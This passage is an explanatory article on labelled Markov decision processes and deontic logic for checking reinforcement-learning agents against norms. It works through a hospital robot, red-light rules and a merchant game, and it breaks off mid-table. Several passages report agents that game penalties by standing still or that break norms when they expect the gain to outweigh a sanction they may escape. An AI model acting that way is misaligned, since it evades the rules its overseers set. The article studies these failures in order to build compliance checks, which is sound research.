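# Labelled Markov decision processes for checking agents against rules

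## Markov decision processes and norms

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Engineers use MDPs to plan robots' movements, and the model underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties. A labelled MDP adds a function that lists which named facts, such as "red_light", hold in each state. A person can use those names to write a rule, and a program can check whether the agent follows it.

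The rules here are norms, the legal, social and ethical standards for what somebody must, must not or may do. Philosophers and legal theorists study them with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. At first, norms and MDPs seem a poor fit, because an MDP contains states, probabilities and numbers, while a norm is stated in words, often with conditions and exceptions.

### States, actions and rewards

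Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, defines an MDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R⟩. S is the set of states, and A gives the actions available in each state. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s, expressed as a single number. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent got there. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats everything outside the decision maker as part of the environment.

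The example used throughout is a hospital robot that has to cross a ward where patients are asleep and leave by a door on the far side. The crossing wakes a patient one time in five. At the door, the robot can leave at once or first send a report, which reduces its reward by 1 and fails to go through one time in ten. After a report, successful or failed, it can only leave. Reaching the state "out" gives a reward of 10 and ends the run.

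| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | cross | woken (0.2) or quiet (0.8) | 0 |
| quiet | go on | door | 0 |
| woken | go on | door | 0 |
| door | leave | out | 10 |
| door | report | sent (0.9) or failed (0.1) | −1 |
| sent | leave | out | 10 |
| failed | leave | out | 10 |

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot has a real choice only at the door, so it has just two deterministic policies, "always leave at once" and "always report first". To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does in the long run, and the value function supplies it:

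V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action from state s, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on, with the agent following π throughout. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later counts for 7.29. The choice of γ also matters for norms. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) calls it debatable whether a future wrong should weigh less than a present one. The hospital robot uses no discounting (γ = 1), and the sum stays finite because every run ends after at most four actions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines value without discounting for problems with a fixed last step.

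The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected total if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a standard MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so the agent never needs to choose actions at random.

For the robot, a few lines of arithmetic settle the matter, working backwards from the exit. From "sent" and from "failed" the robot can only leave, so both states are worth 10. At the door:

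Q(door, leave) = 10

Q(door, report) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 9

Leaving at once earns more than reporting, and the only difference is the reward deducted for the report, so the optimal policy never reports. The value of "start" is 10 under this policy and 9 under one that always reports.

This calculation needs the transition probabilities. An agent that lacks them can learn from experience, and Q-learning is a popular way to do so. The agent keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action, say zero everywhere to begin with. After each step from s to s′ it corrects one entry:

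Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the estimate of the action's value from the latest step and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent closes. With α = 0.5, the entry for leaving the door rises from 0 to 5 the first time the robot leaves, then to 7.5, 8.75 and so on towards 10. The entry for reporting settles towards 9. To try every action, the agent usually picks one at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest entry. Given enough visits to every state and action, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, the estimates converge on the optimal Q-function, and the policy is then to take the action with the highest entry.

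### What a norm is

Deontic logic distinguishes obligations, prohibitions and permissions. O(p) means that p is obligatory and F(p) that p is forbidden. Most authors write P(p) for a permission, but since P already stands for the transition probabilities, Perm(p) is clearer here. The operators are interdefinable, as Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, sets out: to forbid p is to require not-p, and p is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it. Neufeld calls that last notion weak permission, since it amounts to the absence of a ban. A strong permission is one that somebody has explicitly granted, and it often works as an exception to a ban that otherwise stands. (Deontic logicians also recognise constitutive norms, by which one thing counts as another, as leaving a shop without paying counts as theft.)

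Most norms are conditional. O(p|q) means "p is obligatory when q", so O(lock|night), Neufeld's example, is the duty to lock the door at night. When it is night, the unconditional duty O(lock) follows, an inference logicians call factual detachment. Conditional duties also differ in when they must be met. A maintenance obligation applies at every moment its condition holds, like the duty to wear a helmet while cycling. An achievement obligation, once triggered, requires the agent to do something eventually, like the duty to go shopping after one's spouse has asked.

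The hospital has its own rule that the robot must report a waking before it leaves. In the notation this is roughly O(report|woken), an achievement obligation with the departure as its deadline. The formula is only approximate because it leaves out the deadline. Expressing the deadline requires temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

An agent can break a norm, but it cannot move through a wall. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into a test environment in which a newcomer moves around a simulated café, shop or post office among other agents. Walls and the edges of the map block movement, while actions that break the community's norm remain possible. After such an action, the environment marks the offender with a red cross and subtracts a penalty. The newcomer therefore cannot learn what the community allows from which moves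 succeed. In Neufeld's account, a violation is something obligatory that is not the case. A permission cannot be violated, since a person who may enter a room but stays outside has done nothing wrong.

Norms also differ from goals. In *NormGym*, the newcomer can finish its task without obeying the norm, and Li and colleagues built the test episodes so that the shortest route always breaks it. A planner that ignored the norm completed every task but violated the norm each time. Goals can also be met to different degrees, and an agent can sensibly trade some of one for some of another. Alcaraz objects to treating norms this way. If compliance is one more quantity to balance against task performance, a large enough reward will outweigh a violation, whereas a norm is supposed to bind the agent whether or not it benefits from complying.

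Norms overlap with safety constraints but do not reduce to them. Robohub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that never hits anything but behaves so rudely or oddly that human drivers react dangerously.

Norms also have exceptions, which simple lists of forbidden acts handle poorly. Speeding is forbidden, but Neufeld points out that a parent with a dying child in the car ought to speed. A permission can also create an exception to a ban, as when traffic law forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but lets them turn right if it is safe. Philosophers disagree about whether a driver who turns right commits a violation that the permission makes tolerable, or no violation at all. Alcaraz takes the second view and calls the ban "defeated", meaning that the driver has failed to comply with it but has not violated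 it. A system that counts violations has to adopt one of these views, or two observers will get different totals from the same drive.

### Penalties written by hand

The reward-maximising robot breaks the hospital's rule whenever a patient wakes, which happens in 20 per cent of runs. A better memory would not help, because even if the robot remembered waking somebody, reporting it would still reduce its reward by 1. The rule is not part of the MDP, so the robot cannot learn it by optimising reward.

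Adding a penalty to the reward does not by itself make the robot follow the rule, because the state "door" is the same whether or not a patient woke. Suppose the designer subtracts an amount c from the reward for leaving directly from the door. Leaving at once is then worth 10 − c, and reporting first is still worth 9. If c is below 1, the robot never reports. If c is above 1, it reports every time, including the 80 per cent of runs in which nobody woke. No value of c makes it report wakings and only wakings. A penalty on the state "woken" does not help either, because the patient is already awake by then and the choice at the door is unchanged. The designer could split "door" into two states, one for each past, and penalise leaving from only one of them. That works for one rule and seven states, but with more rules, each depending on a different piece of the past, the designer ends up rebuilding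 the model by hand.

Neufeld finds the same weakness across the literature on "ethical" reinforcement learning. Designers must decide which state-action pairs to penalise and by how much, and many published systems leave both decisions to their judgement. The red-light rule shows why the first decision is hard. Applying it requires the ban on proceeding, the permission to turn right when safe, the convention that turning right counts as proceeding, and a definition of "safe", such as keeping at least a metre from other objects. A person can state all that in a few lines, but expressing it as penalties means listing every combination of light, direction and distance in which a move is an offence. In a large state space, that list is too long to complete.

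Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019) describes how fixed values can lead a learner into a local optimum, in which it breaks one norm and keeps collecting the rewards for following the others. Large penalties can also stop agents from completing their tasks. Li and colleagues used a neural-network version of Q-learning to train a separate agent for each of 50 norms, with a reward of 10 for each completed goal and deductions of 20 for each violation and 5 for each collision. Without the deductions, one of their two network designs completed all its tasks in the familiar café, but only 6.7 per cent of episodes were free of violations. With the deductions, task completion fell to 10.7 per cent, while the share of episodes both completed and free of violations rose only to 8.0 per cent. The agents stood still for more than half their steps,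 which can avoid penalties. An additional reward for moving towards the goal raised task completion to 39 per cent, but violation-free completion only to 8.7 per cent.

I would be wrong to read this as a verdict on penalties in general.

The experiment hid the norm from the agents, which had to infer it from the sanctions. It also switched the collision and norm penalties on and off together, so their effects can't be separated. Still, it shows that large penalties in the right places can suppress the task without teaching the rule. When Li and colleagues instead stated the norm in words to a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed 90.7 per cent of episodes without a violation, against 44.0 per cent when it had to infer the norm. A language model is a very different learner from a small network trained from scratch, but the gap between its two scores suggests that much of the difficulty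 lay in inferring the rule, and less in following it.

People also have trouble recovering the rule. Suppose an inspector opens the hospital robot's table and finds that leaving from the door is worth 8. That might be a reward of 10 minus a penalty of 2 for unreported wakings, but the penalty might instead protect the door hinges, or there might be no penalty and a smaller reward. Neufeld notes that when a trained agent misbehaves, its Q-function contains only numbers for pairs of state and action, its policy contains only a choice for each state, and neither contains the reason. Alcaraz adds that one cannot reliably tell whether such an agent favours some norms over others or would break one deliberately.

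The alternative is to keep the rule in a form that people can read and have a program work out the penalties from it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) does this with a second reward function, which assigns a fixed punishment exactly when an automated proof shows that an action violates the norms in the current state. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* adds that an agent could cite norms written as logic to justify conduct that an observer finds questionable. Both depend on a link between the words of the rule and the states of the MDP. The hospital's rule is about waking, reporting and leaving, but so far the state names "woken" and "sent" have meaning only for a human reader, and the robot would behave the same if they were called state 3 and state 5. A labelling function provides the link by assigning to each state the set of named facts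 that are true there.

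## The labelling function

The labelling function, written L, has a one-line definition:

L : S → 2^AP

AP is a finite set of atomic propositions, which are named facts such as "red_light" that are either true or false at a given point. 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP, written this way because a set of n names has 2ⁿ subsets. L takes a state and returns the set of named facts that are true in it. If AP contains only red_light and driving, L can return the empty set ∅, {red_light}, {driving} or {red_light, driving}. Adding L to the four parts of an MDP gives a labelled MDP, ⟨S, A, P, R, L⟩. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni use this model to study agents under norms.

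A fact missing from L(s) is false in s, not unknown, so an empty label set means that none of the named facts hold. Alcaraz draws an example with three states, whose label sets are {dog}, {dog, cold} and ∅. In the third state there is no dog and it is not cold.

Labels are useful because different states can share a label set. A rule about red_light covers every state with that label, whatever the car's position, speed or fuel, so the designer does not have to list those states one by one.

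### Origins in model checking

The labelling function is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Computer scientists call a graph of labelled states a Kripke structure, after the philosopher Saul Kripke. In their Turing lecture, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe it as a set of states, a relation that gives every state at least one successor, and a labelling of each state with the atomic facts true there. In model checking, a program checks whether such a structure satisfies a formula of temporal logic. Clarke and Emerson proposed model checking in 1981 as an alternative to proving programs correct by hand.

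Probabilistic model checking does the same for systems that involve chance, including MDPs. In the manual of PRISM, a tool for this, labels identify sets of states of particular interest. They can appear only in the properties being checked, so they don't affect how the system moves. For instance, to check that an algorithm eventually terminates, the user must first pick out the states where it has terminated. PRISM's *Identifying A Set Of States* equates the expressions that do this with atomic propositions. Storm, another model checker, also accepts models that list their states explicitly. Those models have no variables to refer to, so only labels can pick out their states.

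How likely an agent is to break a rule depends on its policy. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, therefore define two numbers for each formula: the highest and lowest probability that it holds over all schedulers, which are policies that may take the whole history into account. If the lowest probability of keeping a rule is 1, the designer can let the agent learn any policy.

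For the labelled MDP in reinforcement learning, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) cites Fu and Topcu's work of 2014, among others.

### Action names, observations and rewards

Labels are easily confused with the names of actions, because computer scientists also study labelled transition systems, which put action names on the arrows between states. *Reactive Temporal Logic* (2020) gives each transition a source, a target and an action, which may be hidden from observers. According to *Folk Theorems on the Correspondence between State-Based and Event-Based Systems* (2010), Kripke structures emphasise the information in states, while labelled transition systems emphasise the changes between them.

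PRISM's modelling language has both action names and labels. ProVerB's *PRISM language* gives the form of a command as an action name in square brackets, followed by a condition and the possible updates with their probabilities. The hospital robot's report would be a command named [report] that applies at the door and leads to "sent" with probability 0.9 and to "failed" with probability 0.1. A label "report" could pick out the state "sent" alone. The label would then hold only when the report goes through, even though the command occurs whenever the robot tries to report.

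Labels can describe things the agent cannot observe. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. Its state includes the locations of the items and the guests, and it learns to deliver the items to the guests. Its owner then adds a rule that each person gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. Checking this rule requires each guest's identity, age and items received so far, none of which is in the robot's state. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore extract two descriptions from the state of the world, one for the agent and one for the rule. The labels are then a function of the world's state and not of the agent's, since the robot's state can be the same at two moments that involve guests of different ages. The robot also receives features that indicate its progress in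 satisfying the rule, because without them it could not act differently at different stages.

MASA, a software library for reinforcement learning with safety rules, instead computes labels only from the observations that the environment returns, and its documentation page *Labelling Function* warns against using hidden state. This works even when the agent sees only part of its environment, but MASA could check the party rule only if the observation included the guests' ages.

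A label has no numerical value and, unlike a reward, doesn't mark an outcome as good or bad. MASA puts labels in a separate dictionary and leaves the observation and the reward unchanged. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a reward machine adds rewards in a second step. This finite-state machine takes label sets as input and outputs numbers. The same fact can also be relevant to a reward and a norm that conflict. Neufeld and colleagues built a game in which a merchant crosses a forest, collects wood and ore and takes them to market. The merchant earns a reward for picking up wood, but one norm forbids picking up a second piece, and the label has_wood is the same for both.

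### Computing labels on arrival

A designer can write out a table of labels for seven states, but not for a car whose position and speed are real numbers, because it has infinitely many states. Alcaraz points out that a program can compute the labels when the agent enters a state, from the agent's observations or from properties of the state. MASA does this at the start of each run and after every step. In its example, the function can label infinitely many states with two tests, adding one label if a coordinate x is below zero and another if the agent has reached the goal.

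AP is finite, but the number of possible label sets can be large. The merchant's game has 29 atomic propositions: 25 for what lies in the merchant's own cell and the four around it, two for what it carries, one for being under attack and one for having just collected something. That allows 2²⁹ label sets, about 537 million, although many can never occur because a cell cannot hold both a tree and a rock. Each additional proposition doubles the work for an algorithm that goes through all of 2^AP.

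Computing the labels on arrival also means relying on whatever detects the facts. *Reward Machines* (2020) assumes that the event detectors behind the labelling function work perfectly, but notes that this is unrealistic in many real problems. Even perfect labels may leave out something important. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward from the trace, the sequence of label sets that one run produces. Norms need the same condition, because if a run that breaks a rule and a run that keeps it produce the same trace, no rule written in those labels can distinguish them.

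### States, actions or transitions

Neufeld and colleagues use two examples to explain why their first algorithm, which uses only state labels, cannot handle norms about actions. The first is O(stop|red_light), the duty to stop at a red light. The light is part of the state, but stopping is an action the agent takes there. The program finds red_light in the label set and derives the duty to stop, but finds no stop label. It therefore reports a violation as soon as the car reaches the light, even if the driver then stops. The second is F(drink|driving), the ban on drinking while driving. The label set contains driving but not drink, so the program reports no violation, even if the driver drinks next.

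The remedy is to describe an action by the labels before and after it. Picking up wood becomes "at_wood, then at_collected", which works because a merchant standing at a piece of wood can reach at_collected only by picking it up. Cutting down a tree becomes "at_tree, then at_wood", but this is ambiguous when a piece of wood already lies in the cell next to a tree. A merchant that walks from the tree to the wood produces the same two labels without cutting anything, so a ban on cutting would also forbid the walk.

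A condition in *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection* (2009) explains the difference. In systems with labels on both states and transitions, the labels of the source and target states must determine the label of the transition between them. Picking up wood meets this condition, but cutting down a tree does not if there is loose wood next to a tree.

Another remedy is to put the labels on pairs of a state and an action:

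L : S × Act → 2^AP

Act is the set of all actions. Stopping at the light now gets the labels {red_light, stop}, and driving on gets {red_light, proceed}. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use this form in the 2025 paper behind the Robohub article. An earlier version of their method, from 2024, added the action's name to the state's labels, L(s) ∪ {a}, so an action had the same name in every state. In the newer form, the name can depend on the state, so that turning right adds "proceed" at a junction and nothing in a car park. The disadvantage is that the designer can then leave the convention "turning right counts as proceeding" implicit in the labelling function. With plain action names, the designer has to write it down as a constitutive norm, where others can read it.

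*Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) also labels state-action pairs, and mentions in a footnote that a more complex function could take the next state into account. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* uses this third form, L : S × A × S → 2^AP. It matters when an action can have more than one outcome, as the hospital robot's report can.

| Labels on | Stopping at a red light | A report that fails to go through | When the labels are available |
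|---|---|---|---|
| States | Invisible, unless the next state records it | Distinct from a successful one | On arrival in the state |
| State-action pairs | Visible | Same label as a successful one | Before the agent acts |
| Transitions | Visible | Distinct from a successful one | After the outcome |

The last column matters for prevention because a program can compute L(s, a) for every available action and rule out any that would break a rule before the agent chooses. With transition labels, the program must first predict the outcome, which requires the transition probabilities or an estimate of them.

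### Moving labels from transitions to states

Some tools accept only state labels, but a designer can convert transition labels into state labels. In De Nicola and Vaandrager's translation, which *Reactive Temporal Logic* describes, each transition with a visible action gets a new state halfway along it, and the label moves to that state. In an MDP, the halfway state would have a single action that leads to the original target with probability 1.

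The hospital robot's model has seven states and nine transitions. If all nine transitions had labels, the model would grow to 16 states and its longest run would grow from four steps to eight. A formula about "the next state" would then refer to a halfway point, so the designer would have to rewrite it. The designer would also have to replace the discount factor γ with √γ to keep the old values, because the same γ applied over twice as many steps would shrink later rewards too much.

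*A Constructive Equivalence between Computation Tree Logic and Failure Trace Testing* (2019) splits the existing states instead. A state that can evolve differently under different actions becomes several states, whose labels are the actions that come next. The robot's "door" would become "door, about to leave" and "door, about to report". This is harmless in a description of everything a system might do, but in an MDP the agent would have to commit to its next action on the way into a state, perhaps before it knows which state it will reach. The designer can avoid this by making one copy of each state for every action that leads into it, which multiplies the number of states by up to the number of actions.

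*Folk Theorems on the Correspondence between State-Based and Event-Based Systems* observes that translating a labelled transition system into a Kripke structure and back produces a system incomparable to the original, because each translation adds its own artefacts. It is simpler to put the labels in the right place from the start. For norms about what an agent does, that place is usually the state-action pair.

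### Facts and verdicts

The labels red_light and has_wood record facts. A designer can also define a label such as "violation", which records a verdict. Real tools use both kinds of label. The example in MASA returns "goal", a fact, and "unsafe", which is close to a verdict. The PRISM manual has a label "fail" that holds when the temperature is above 100 and the alarm is off, which encodes the norm that the alarm must be on above that temperature.

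If the log of a run contains "violation" at step 12, an inspector cannot tell which rule the agent broke or whether anybody considered an exception. The label is hardly more informative than a penalty of −5. If the log instead contains red_light and proceed, the inspector can compare them with the written rule, and the driver can dispute the facts (the light was still amber) or the rule (right turns are exempt).

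Fact labels also still work when the rules change. Neufeld and colleagues gave their merchant three sets of norms and kept the same labels. In the first set, picking up wood counts as deforestation, with an exception for a merchant that carries none. The second extends this to cutting down trees. The third forbids entering dangerous areas and requires the merchant to negotiate if it is in one anyway. With verdict labels, each change would have required a new labelling function, and old logs could not have been checked against the new rules unless somebody had kept the underlying states.

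This flexibility is limited because a new rule may concern something that nobody labelled. A hospital that starts to regulate noise, for example, will need a new label for it. Neufeld and colleagues prove that their translation of norms into temporal formulas is correct, but only for norms that refer to AP or to terms that constitutive norms define from AP.

Verdict labels are still reasonable when there is one fixed rule that nobody expects to revise, since a single name then replaces several. PRISM's "fail" is also transparent, because anyone can check the line that defines it. A verdict that comes from a long program or a trained classifier is much harder to challenge. Even the merchant's label at_danger contains somebody's judgement of what is dangerous, so the distinction between facts and verdicts is not sharp. A sensible default is to use labels for the most basic facts the detectors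 can supply and to leave judgements to written norms.

### Norms inside the model

Other designs build the norms into the decision process. An early example is *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010), in which a self-interested agent breaks a norm when it expects to gain more than it will lose from the sanction. The agent first decides which norms it is willing to consider breaking. For the rest, it removes forbidden actions from its options and, where an action is obligatory, removes every alternative.

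For each norm that it might break, the agent copies its MDP and changes the copy to represent conditions after the sanction, when some actions may be unavailable or have different outcomes. It then splits the transitions of the action that breaks the norm between the two MDPs, according to the probability of detection. Suppose the hospital forbade crossing the ward and caught half of all offenders. The robot's 0.2 chance of reaching "woken" would become 0.1 in the original MDP and 0.1 in the copy, and its 0.8 chance of reaching "quiet" would become 0.4 in each.

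The design can represent sanctions that a simple deduction from the reward cannot, such as the loss of a licence. It also makes the model larger. Three norms would turn the robot's seven states into 28. Each norm names a particular action in a particular state, so the designer must split the "door" state by what happened before in order to include the duty to report a waking.

*Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) defines a Normative MDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, N, D⟩. T is the transition function, N is the set of norms, and D(n) is the probability that the authority detects a violation of norm n. Each norm has an activation condition φ, a normative condition ψ and a penalty. An agent violates an obligation in a state where φ holds and ψ does not, and a prohibition in a state where both hold. The definition therefore presupposes something like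 a labelling function to specify which conditions hold in each state.

Meneguzzi and colleagues use the example of the Parking World, a five-by-five grid with a no-parking cell in the middle. An agent that stops there receives −1 if the authority detects it and 0.5 if not. If D is the probability of detection, a stop is worth 0.5 − 1.5D on average, which is positive only when D is below one third. The researchers trained eleven agents at values of D from 0 to 1 and then put them all in a world where D was 0.5. Agents trained under laxer enforcement received more sanctions than they expected and could infer that their policy was wrong, while those trained under stricter enforcement had no such evidence and no reason to change. An authority could exploit this by checking newcomers often at first and less often later.

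Detection probability belongs in a model of enforcement, which predicts what a self-interested agent will do when inspectors miss some offences. It is irrelevant to checking whether an agent follows a rule, because an undetected violation is still a violation. Building norms into the MDP also makes them harder to revise. Fagundes and colleagues keep the list of norms outside the agent, but the agent has to rebuild its enlarged MDP whenever it takes a new norm into account. In the design Robohub describes, the norms and their penalties are in a separate restraining bolt, which shares a labelling function with the MDP. A new norm may still require more training, but the labels and the original model stay the same.

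### The hospital robot's labels

Three names are enough for the hospital's rule: AP = {woke, report, exit}. The state "woken" gets {woke}, "sent" gets {report} and "out" gets {exit}. The other four states get the empty set. The robot's runs then produce traces such as these:

| What happens | Trace |
|---|---|
| Nobody wakes, the robot leaves | ∅, ∅, ∅, {exit} |
| A patient wakes, the robot leaves | ∅, {woke}, ∅, {exit} |
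| A patient wakes, the report goes through | ∅, {woke}, ∅, {report}, {exit} |
| A patient wakes, the report fails | ∅, {woke}, ∅, ∅, {exit} |

All of these labels record facts, but the choice of labels determines whether a failed attempt to report counts as a report under the rule. Here it does not, because "failed" has no label. A robot that always tries to report will leave with an unreported waking in 2 per cent of runs (0.2 × 0.1), and one that never tries will do so in 20 per cent. These are the lowest and highest rates possible under any policy. If the designer labelled the action of reporting instead, the lowest rate would be zero. The choice depends on whether the hospital wants the robot to make an effort or wants a nurse to know that a patient is awake. The designer here has assumed that the hospital wants the nurse to know.

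The label set at the door is empty in every run, so a program that checks only that state cannot determine whether the robot still has to make a report.

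## From facts to a violation in a single state

The robot's duty to report depends on something that happened earlier, but many norms, such as speed limits, red lights and no-parking zones, depend only on what is true now. To check such a norm, a program needs just one label set and a way to map the names in it to the words of the rule. The names come from detectors and are concrete, such as red_light or turn_right, but laws and moral rules tend to use broader words, such as "proceed", "safe" or "theft".

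### Counts-as rules

Constitutive norms connect the two vocabularies. Neufeld and colleagues write them as C(X, Y|Z), meaning "X counts as Y in context Z". The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who distinguished brute facts, which hold regardless of human institutions, from institutional facts, which exist only because of them. For example, it is a brute fact that a car is travelling at 65 km/h and an institutional fact that it is speeding.

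Neufeld gives the example of a normative system that forbids violating patient privacy. If somebody opens file X, a program cannot derive a violation from that fact and the ban alone, because the ban is about privacy and the fact is about a file. It can derive the violation if the designer adds the constitutive norm "opening file X counts as violating patient privacy". The designer could instead ban opening file X directly, but a person reading that ban would not learn the reason for it.

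The context can include exceptions. In Alcaraz's version of the shoplifting example, leaving with an unpaid item counts as stealing unless the person manages the shop. Constitutive norms can also form chains. For example, milk counts as an item, and taking an unpaid item counts as theft. A program applies the norms repeatedly until no new fact appears. Alcaraz advises against long chains because they make the norms harder to design. He would have the program that reads the state produce more facts, so that each conclusion needs only one constitutive norm. This shortens the rules but moves some judgements out of them. In his taxi example, "no traffic" reaches the norms as a fact, so someone has to decide outside the norms how few cars count as no traffic.

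### Defeasible deontic logic

Constitutive norms do not settle which obligations hold when rules conflict. In classical logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove any, whereas an exception has to remove one. Defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced, allows this. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which says which of two conflicting rules is stronger. The rules come in three kinds:

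- A strict rule (→) always delivers its conclusion when its conditions hold.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) delivers its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- A defeater (⇝) can block the conclusion of a defeasible rule but cannot establish a conclusion of its own.

An O or P after the arrow means that the conclusion is an obligation or a permission. The red-light rule then takes five lines, including one about fog to show a defeater at work:

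| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| turn_right → proceed | Turning right counts as proceeding |
| clear ⇒ safe | A turn with nothing within a metre is normally safe |
| fog ⇝ ¬safe | In fog, that no longer follows |
| red_light ⇒O ¬proceed | At a red light, drivers must not proceed |
| turn_right, safe ⇒P proceed | Drivers may proceed by turning right if it is safe |

The superiority relation ranks the permission above the ban. Suppose the facts are red_light and turn_right. The strict rule yields "proceed", and the ban yields O(¬proceed). The program cannot derive "safe", so the permission does not apply and the driver is in violation. If "clear" is also a fact, the program can derive "safe", so the permission applies and outranks the ban. O(¬proceed) is then no longer provable, and the same turn is legal. With "fog" as a fourth fact, the defeater blocks "safe" without proving that the turn is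 dangerous, so the permission no longer applies and the driver is in violation again.

Neufeld and colleagues use a theorem prover called SPINdle, which marks each conclusion as provable or refutable. The notation +∂O p means that O(p) is defeasibly provable, and −∂C p means that p is not provable as a fact, either because the opposite is provable or because an exhaustive search for a proof has failed. A violation occurs when O(p) is provable and p is not.

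With this definition, a failure to prove compliance counts as a failure to comply. This works for a duty to do something, because a missing "stop" label means that the car did not stop, but it can produce false violations of bans. A ban on speeding is the obligation O(¬speeding), so a car that keeps to the limit complies only if the prover can derive ¬speeding. If the facts include only the labels that are present, the prover cannot derive ¬speeding from an empty label set, and the program reports a violation. The designer therefore has to either add ¬speeding to the facts whenever the "speeding" label is absent, following the labelled MDP's convention that a missing label is false, or include a default rule, ⇒ ¬speeding.

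If one rule requires p, another requires ¬p, and neither is stronger, the prover derives neither obligation. The program then reports no violation, whatever the agent does, and a designer who forgot to rank the rules gets no warning.

### Testing every label set

Neufeld's normative supervisor calls the prover at every step of a run. In their 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues instead do the reasoning before training and turn the results into a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which existing tools for safe reinforcement learning accept. The formula is meant to be a compliance specification, true of exactly those paths on which the agent breaks no norm.

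Their first algorithm, FindBadStates, starts with an empty list. It takes each subset Γ of AP in turn, gives the prover Γ as the facts and the norms as the rules, and collects every p for which O(p) is provable. If at least one such p is not provable as a fact, Γ goes on the list. After the last subset, the algorithm returns the list of bad label sets. It doesn't use the transition probabilities, and it doesn't need to know which label sets can occur. The formula then tells the agent to stay out of every state with a bad label set:

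Φ = ⋀ G(¬⋀Γ), with one G(¬⋀Γ) for each bad label set Γ

Here ⋀Γ means that all the propositions in Γ are true, and G means "always".

FindBadStates cannot see actions, so a second algorithm, ClassifyActions, corrects its list. Its extra input is a table with three entries for each action: the action's name, a condition that holds before it and a condition that holds after it. For every Γ and every action, the algorithm adds the action's name to the facts and calls the prover again. There are two cases in which it changes something:

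- Γ is on the bad list, but with this action the agent meets all its obligations. The algorithm takes Γ off the list and records the action as mandatory there. Stopping at a red light is an example.
- Γ is not on the bad list, but with this action the agent breaks an obligation. The algorithm records the action as prohibited there. Drinking while driving is an example.

Each record becomes a formula, in which X means "in the next state":

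Mandatory: G(⋀Γ → (before ∧ X after))

Prohibited: G(⋀Γ → ¬(before ∧ X after))

The pseudocode goes wrong when an agent can meet a duty in more than one way. Suppose people must leave a building when there is a fire, and the building has a front door and a back door. {fire} is on the bad list. If the algorithm tests the front door first, it records "use the front door" as mandatory and takes {fire} off the list. It then records nothing for the back door, because {fire} is no longer on the list. The resulting formula requires everybody to use the front door. If the algorithm tested the back door first, the formula would require the back door instead. The Java code in Neufeld's dissertation follows the same steps. It also stores only one prohibited action for each label set, so a second one overwrites the first.

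Both algorithms take exponential time in the number of propositions. Ten propositions have 1,024 subsets, and 20 have 1,048,576. With eight actions to test, each subset needs nine calls to the prover, one without an action and one for each action. That makes 9,216 calls for ten propositions and about 9.4 million for 20. If each call took a millisecond, ten propositions would take about nine seconds, 20 would take more than two and a half hours, and the 29 in the merchant's game would take about eight weeks. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the algorithms need to run only once, before training. A designer can also leave out every proposition that no norm depends on, since those propositions can't change a verdict.

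### The environmentally friendly merchant

The merchant travels through the forest to the market. It can move in four directions, fight, extract wood from a tree or ore from a rock, pick up what it has extracted, and unload what it carries. It may not step straight back into the cell it just left. It earns rewards for extracting items, picking them up and delivering them to the market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape. Trying to escape always fails in the version that Neufeld and colleagues tested.

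Their environmentally friendly norms begin with the version in which only picking up wood counts as deforestation. In defeasible deontic logic, they are:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⇒ env | The merchant is normally environmentally friendly |
| ⇒O env | It must be environmentally friendly |
| deforest → ¬env | Deforestation is not environmentally friendly |
| at_wood, pickup → deforest | Picking up wood counts as deforestation |
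| ¬has_wood ⇒P pickup | A merchant without wood may pick some up |

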